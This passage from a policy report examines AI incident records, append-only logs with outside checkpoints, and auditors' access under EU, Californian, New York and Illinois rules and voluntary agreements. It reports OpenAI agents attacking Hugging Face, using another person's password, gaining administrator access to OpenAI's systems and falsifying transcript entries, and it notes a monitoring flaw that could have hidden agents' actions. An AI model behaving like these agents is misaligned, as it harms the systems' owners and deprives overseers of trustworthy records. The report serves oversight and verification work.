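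| Information to keep | Contents | Question it could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | The agent's instructions, the material it read, its written reasoning, its actions and their times | Where did the agent find the password, and why did it use it? |
| System documentation | The exact version of the model, its settings and recent changes | Did a recent update make this behaviour more likely? |
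| Tool information | The tools available to the agent, their permissions and errors, and their state before and after use | Why could the agent open that database? |

An agent's written reasoning is useful but not conclusive evidence of why it acted, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep records from the surrounding software, such as filters that check the agent's output. An investigator who has only the model's output might blame the model for a fault in a filter.

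Investigators who want to run the event again need the same version of the model and the same settings, including the random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices.

Ezell and colleagues say an incident report can leave out personal data, while the developer keeps the full records for investigators who ask. They recommend that developers keep these records for a default period, extend it when an investigation requires it, and keep records longer for agents that do risky work, such as making purchases.

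The storage period matters because developers can notice incidents late. In 2025, Anthropic kept its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its policies. If a developer applied a 30-day limit to its internal tests and noticed an incident after three months, the transcript would already be deleted, and investigators couldn't recover it from a hash in the log.

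The developer can store the transcripts outside the log and log only a hash of each part as the agent produces it. The agent's machine should send each part to separate storage immediately, so that a crash or an intruder can't remove it before the developer has logged its hash.

### The investigation at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers study its agents' records. Two came from METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

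OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, on topics including the agents' instructions, reasoning, collaboration and any attempts to hide their actions. The agreement did not cover the message boards that agents had used in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation.

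On their first visit, which began at the end of July, the researchers received about 80 transcripts. They asked for more and got about 200 others, along with a copy of the message board. OpenAI had assembled these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address.

To find out how much was missing, the researchers took 15 messages about the attack from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only 3. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and could trace only 25%. The set therefore covered a minority of the activity they were studying, even though it looked large.

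The researchers had already asked for broader records on 3 August. OpenAI at first kept to the existing set, saying that complete records would take substantially longer to assemble. For the third visit, in mid-August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them from the earlier set. It had selected these with a simple text search for the board's name in two models' test runs from 7 to 13 July. With both sets, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and could work out how agents had organised large joint projects.

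The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't feasibly reconstruct these in the time available. The researchers estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. For example, if an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:20 at step 140, they would place step 110 at 10:05.

They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds. Of the estimates, 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test also over-represented busy stretches of a run, where known times were close together. Ordinary timestamps would have made these estimates unnecessary.

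OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the researchers noticed no sign that it had. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. As far as the researchers could tell, all of the falsifications occurred in small tests.

### Tracing 100 messages

The researchers repeated their completeness check on the larger set. They drew 100 messages at random from those written on the board between 7 and 13 July, excluding shared files. An AI system then searched the transcripts for the action that produced each message.

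| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action | 93 |
| Found a likely agent but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it, because many were incomplete. Some ended early, and others lost a section when the agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state.

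One message in the sample of 100 was a complete failure. At 95% confidence, the true share of messages from agents outside the data could therefore be as high as 4.7%, so the share from agents in the data could be as low as about 95%. By the same calculation, the share of messages with a traceable action could be as low as about 87%. These figures assume that the AI system matched the messages correctly.

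The researchers tested the transcripts by starting from the messages, much as the auditor starts from shipping documents to look for unrecorded sales. But OpenAI had selected the 1,196 transcripts by searching for the board's name, and the 100 messages came from the same board. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without using the board, the search would have missed its transcript, and the check wouldn't have shown that it was missing.

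Agents also communicated elsewhere, for example by sharing files on an outside service. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the package store. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully. Their searches of the transcripts suggested that the other channels carried a small minority of the communication.

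### What an append-only log would have changed

If OpenAI had logged the start of every test run and a hash of each part of its transcript, and had sent METR a checkpoint every day, the researchers could have checked that the transcripts they received in August were the ones OpenAI had committed to in July. They wouldn't have had to take OpenAI's word that it had removed nothing after each daily checkpoint.

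The log would also have made the selection of transcripts visible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. The researchers would have known on the first day, from the records of the agents' starts, how many transcripts existed, and could have asked for any of them by number. A random sample could have exposed a group of agents that the searches had missed, though it would have been a poor way to study the attack. If there were 30,000 agents, for example, the 1,200 on the board would be 4% of them, and a sample of 285 would include only about 11.

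For a targeted search, the researchers could have agreed on search terms with OpenAI and run them over every transcript in the log. The number of matches would have shown whether the set they received was complete. Without such a log, they didn't get a nearly complete set until the third visit.

The message board needed similar protection. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they couldn't rule it out. OpenAI couldn't have singled out the board for recording before recognising that it was important, but it could have hashed the whole package store every night. A checkpoint from 13 July would then have exposed any later change to the messages that were in the store that night.

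A log of the evidence itself could have prevented another uncertainty. OpenAI told the researchers that its switch to a new package store on 6 July had erased the messages on the earlier board, but wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the old store's storage. Both statements can be true, since the new store started empty, but the researchers saw no board activity from before the switch. If OpenAI had logged the preservation of the old storage, the researchers would have known it existed and could have asked for it.

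Storage outside the agents' environment might also have preserved the stretches lost in resets. The log would keep everything up to the reset, and the program would then record that a reset had occurred.

The log wouldn't have exposed the agents' false entries, because the entries were false when first recorded. To find them, an investigator would need a second record from a place the agents couldn't reach, as in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. The log also wouldn't have covered messages that agents exchanged on services OpenAI wasn't recording.

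Even a perfect append-only log also wouldn't have made the records easier to read, so investigators would still have depended on AI systems they couldn't fully trust. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the researchers used AI to search and summarise them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express.

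### Objections to the terms

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist took part in the investigation, criticized it for covering only a small part of the events, and "arguably not even the most important parts", in a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the causes.

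That objection is fair, because the period under investigation ended on 13 July and the agents' access to OpenAI's infrastructure grew most on 19 July. The period was formally 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven, and The Indian Express also describes the scope as a single week.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, disagreed that trade secrets justify limited access. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

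Wijk and colleagues disclose that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment apart from the computing credits.

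The researchers also acknowledge feeling pressure because METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and no contract term would remove that pressure. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They write that this affected their judgement in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent for the industry.

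The researchers got to read more than a thousand transcripts, which is more than some outsiders have obtained. Casar complains that Anthropic didn't release the logs he requested in August. He argues that without them, nobody outside the company can evaluate its claim that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented its incidents. By then, Anthropic had agreed to an independent review by METR.

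If an append-only log's daily checkpoints had covered every test run, METR would have held a commitment to the transcripts of 14 to 19 July without seeing them. The log wouldn't have given METR the right to read anything outside the agreed scope, but a regulator or court that obtained those transcripts in 2027 could check them against METR's checkpoints. OpenAI could still delete the transcripts or refuse to hand them over, but it couldn't substitute edited versions without detection.

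## What do present rules and access agreements let auditors read?

No law now in force gives an outside auditor a general right to read an AI developer's records. Regulators receive some reports, and a few auditors see much more under voluntary agreements with developers. The developer nearly always writes the records and keeps the only full copy.

### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act is the current rule that comes closest to requiring a log. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Each system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works in use.

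Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. A national authority can obtain the logs from the provider by making a reasoned request.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

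Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, signatures or outside copies, and it doesn't forbid the provider from changing a record later, so a company could comply with an ordinary database that its administrators can edit. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* concludes that the Act demands records a stranger can verify, even where its wording asks only for documentation, but the wording doesn't support this. The post gives the example of a dispute eighteen months after an event, but by then the provider could lawfully have deleted the log.

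Article 12 also wouldn't require any of the eight records in the example log, because it covers high-risk systems in use, not training runs or laboratory tests. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have had separate duties since August 2025. Under Article 53, they must document each model, including the computing used to train it, and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. For the most capable models, Article 55 also requires them to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.

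This documentation is a kind of compute record, but it isn't append-only. The developer must keep it up to date, which can mean replacing old figures, and Article 53 doesn't require proof of what an earlier version contained. The Act recommends, but doesn't require, that large developers use outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

### What counts as an incident in California

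Of three similar American state laws, only California's SB 53 is already in force. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and death or bodily injury results.
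- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

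The developer in the example probably wouldn't have to report either of its incidents. Nobody was hurt when the model in record 3 reached the internet. The agent in record 6 used someone else's password, but the developer could argue that this didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that even the attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger mandatory reporting.

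Governor Gavin Newsom has since asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, a panel of experts recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the panel wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. None of these proposals is law yet.

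### When the deadline starts

| State | Law takes effect | Deadline for a report | Event that starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |

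California and Illinois also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois developers will report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York developers will report to the Department of Financial Services (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*), where a new office will also be able to write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

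The New York entry in the last column follows the terms the governor set out when signing the original bill, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under that wording, a developer can spend three months deciding whether an event was an incident without missing a deadline. The Illinois wording is stricter because the reporting period can start before staff have decided.

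In each state, the regulator has to know what the developer's staff knew and when, and most of the evidence is in the developer's own files. A log of alerts and decisions, with daily checkpoints sent outside the company, would stop the developer from changing those dates later.

### What the states can check

The state's form for reporting an incident under SB 53 must ask for the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services must review each report, but the law gives it no power to inspect the logs or transcripts behind it.

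Under SB 53, the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law also protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, which gives the state a source of information besides the developer's own reports.

Once the developer has filed a report, it can't edit the state's copy. If it learns more, it may file an amended report, much as the writer of an append-only log corrects an error by adding a new record. Filing protects only the few sentences in the report, and the developer can still change the records they summarise.

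The law is weaker on documents the developer publishes with redactions, such as its safety framework. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, but that text stays in its own possession. If the developer published a salted hash of the full text beside the redacted version, an inspector could later confirm that the retained text was the one it had redacted.

The public can't get the incident reports through records requests, and even state lawmakers may receive versions without the details that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents. The first is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

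*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues defend this as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. But they write that California must still ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and needs a stronger system of outside evaluation. One of the report's writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic.

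From 2029, California will require anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register and keep audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) stresses that the new laws don't require any developer to commission an audit. If a developer gave its auditor checkpoints from its log, the auditor's ten-year file would be a good place to keep them.

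From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance and internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York dropped a similar audit requirement from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

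### Agreements that developers chose to sign

Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to assess, so an auditor hired in December may at first have little to measure those controls against.

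According to Infosecurity Magazine, the auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board. The published commitments don't list any records that an auditor may read, so access depends on each contract.

Anthropic has gone well beyond the accord. In October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In September it had announced the same kind of access for evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses.

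In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessors will work inside the company within agreed limits. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for an access pilot from 21 July to 11 August, separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

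The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. An auditor who read only the monitoring records would have seen no sign of them. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The researchers weren't free to disclose the redactions independently, so readers can't judge how much is missing.

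With this kind of access, an auditor inside the company might read a record on the day someone writes it, much sooner than any legal deadline. But an auditor who can't take a copy or hash of the record out of the building will have little proof if someone edits it later.

### What auditors ask for, and why developers refuse

Auditors complain most about time and bargaining power. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model and got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms and that only legal mandates would change this. California's expert panel suggested that state officials assign auditors to companies, so that auditors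 wouldn't depend on the companies for work.

How much an auditor needs to see depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, how many queries they could make and how much of a model's internal calculations they could see. For estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and more computing helped more than seeing the model's internal calculations.

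Access to the model's internals was decisive, however, when the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different query. A developer that wants to keep its model closed could therefore offer more queries for a fairness audit, but extra queries would be a poor substitute for internal access in an audit of whether its reported answers are genuine.

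Both experiments used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large systems. Goyal and colleagues mention logs only as something others could add to their method. Logs are probably harder to replace with other resources, because no number of queries to a model will reveal what happened in a past test.

Developers resist wider access mainly to protect trade secrets, private data and security. These worries have some basis, because even people who can only send queries to a model have extracted training data, copied some of its abilities into another model and bypassed its safeguards. The Straits Times reports that companies also fear evaluators working in their offices could carry secrets to rivals. The California Legislature defended secrecy on public-interest grounds, saying that disclosing an incident report could threaten public safety or hamper the response.

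All these reasons concern the contents of records, so they justify redacting an incident report or keeping an auditor's laptop in the building, but not withholding a checkpoint.

### Checkpoints held outside the developer

Neither SB 53 nor Article 12 requires a developer to send checkpoints to anyone. The law firms' accounts of the New York and Illinois laws don't mention such a duty, and neither do the published terms of the accord, Anthropic's agreement with METR, or OpenAI's agreements with its assessors.

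A private contract may contain such a clause, but a regulator couldn't rely on it without knowing about it. The six companies in the accord have to hire their auditors by 31 December. Without any new law, each auditor could ask for a daily checkpoint by email as a condition of taking the job.
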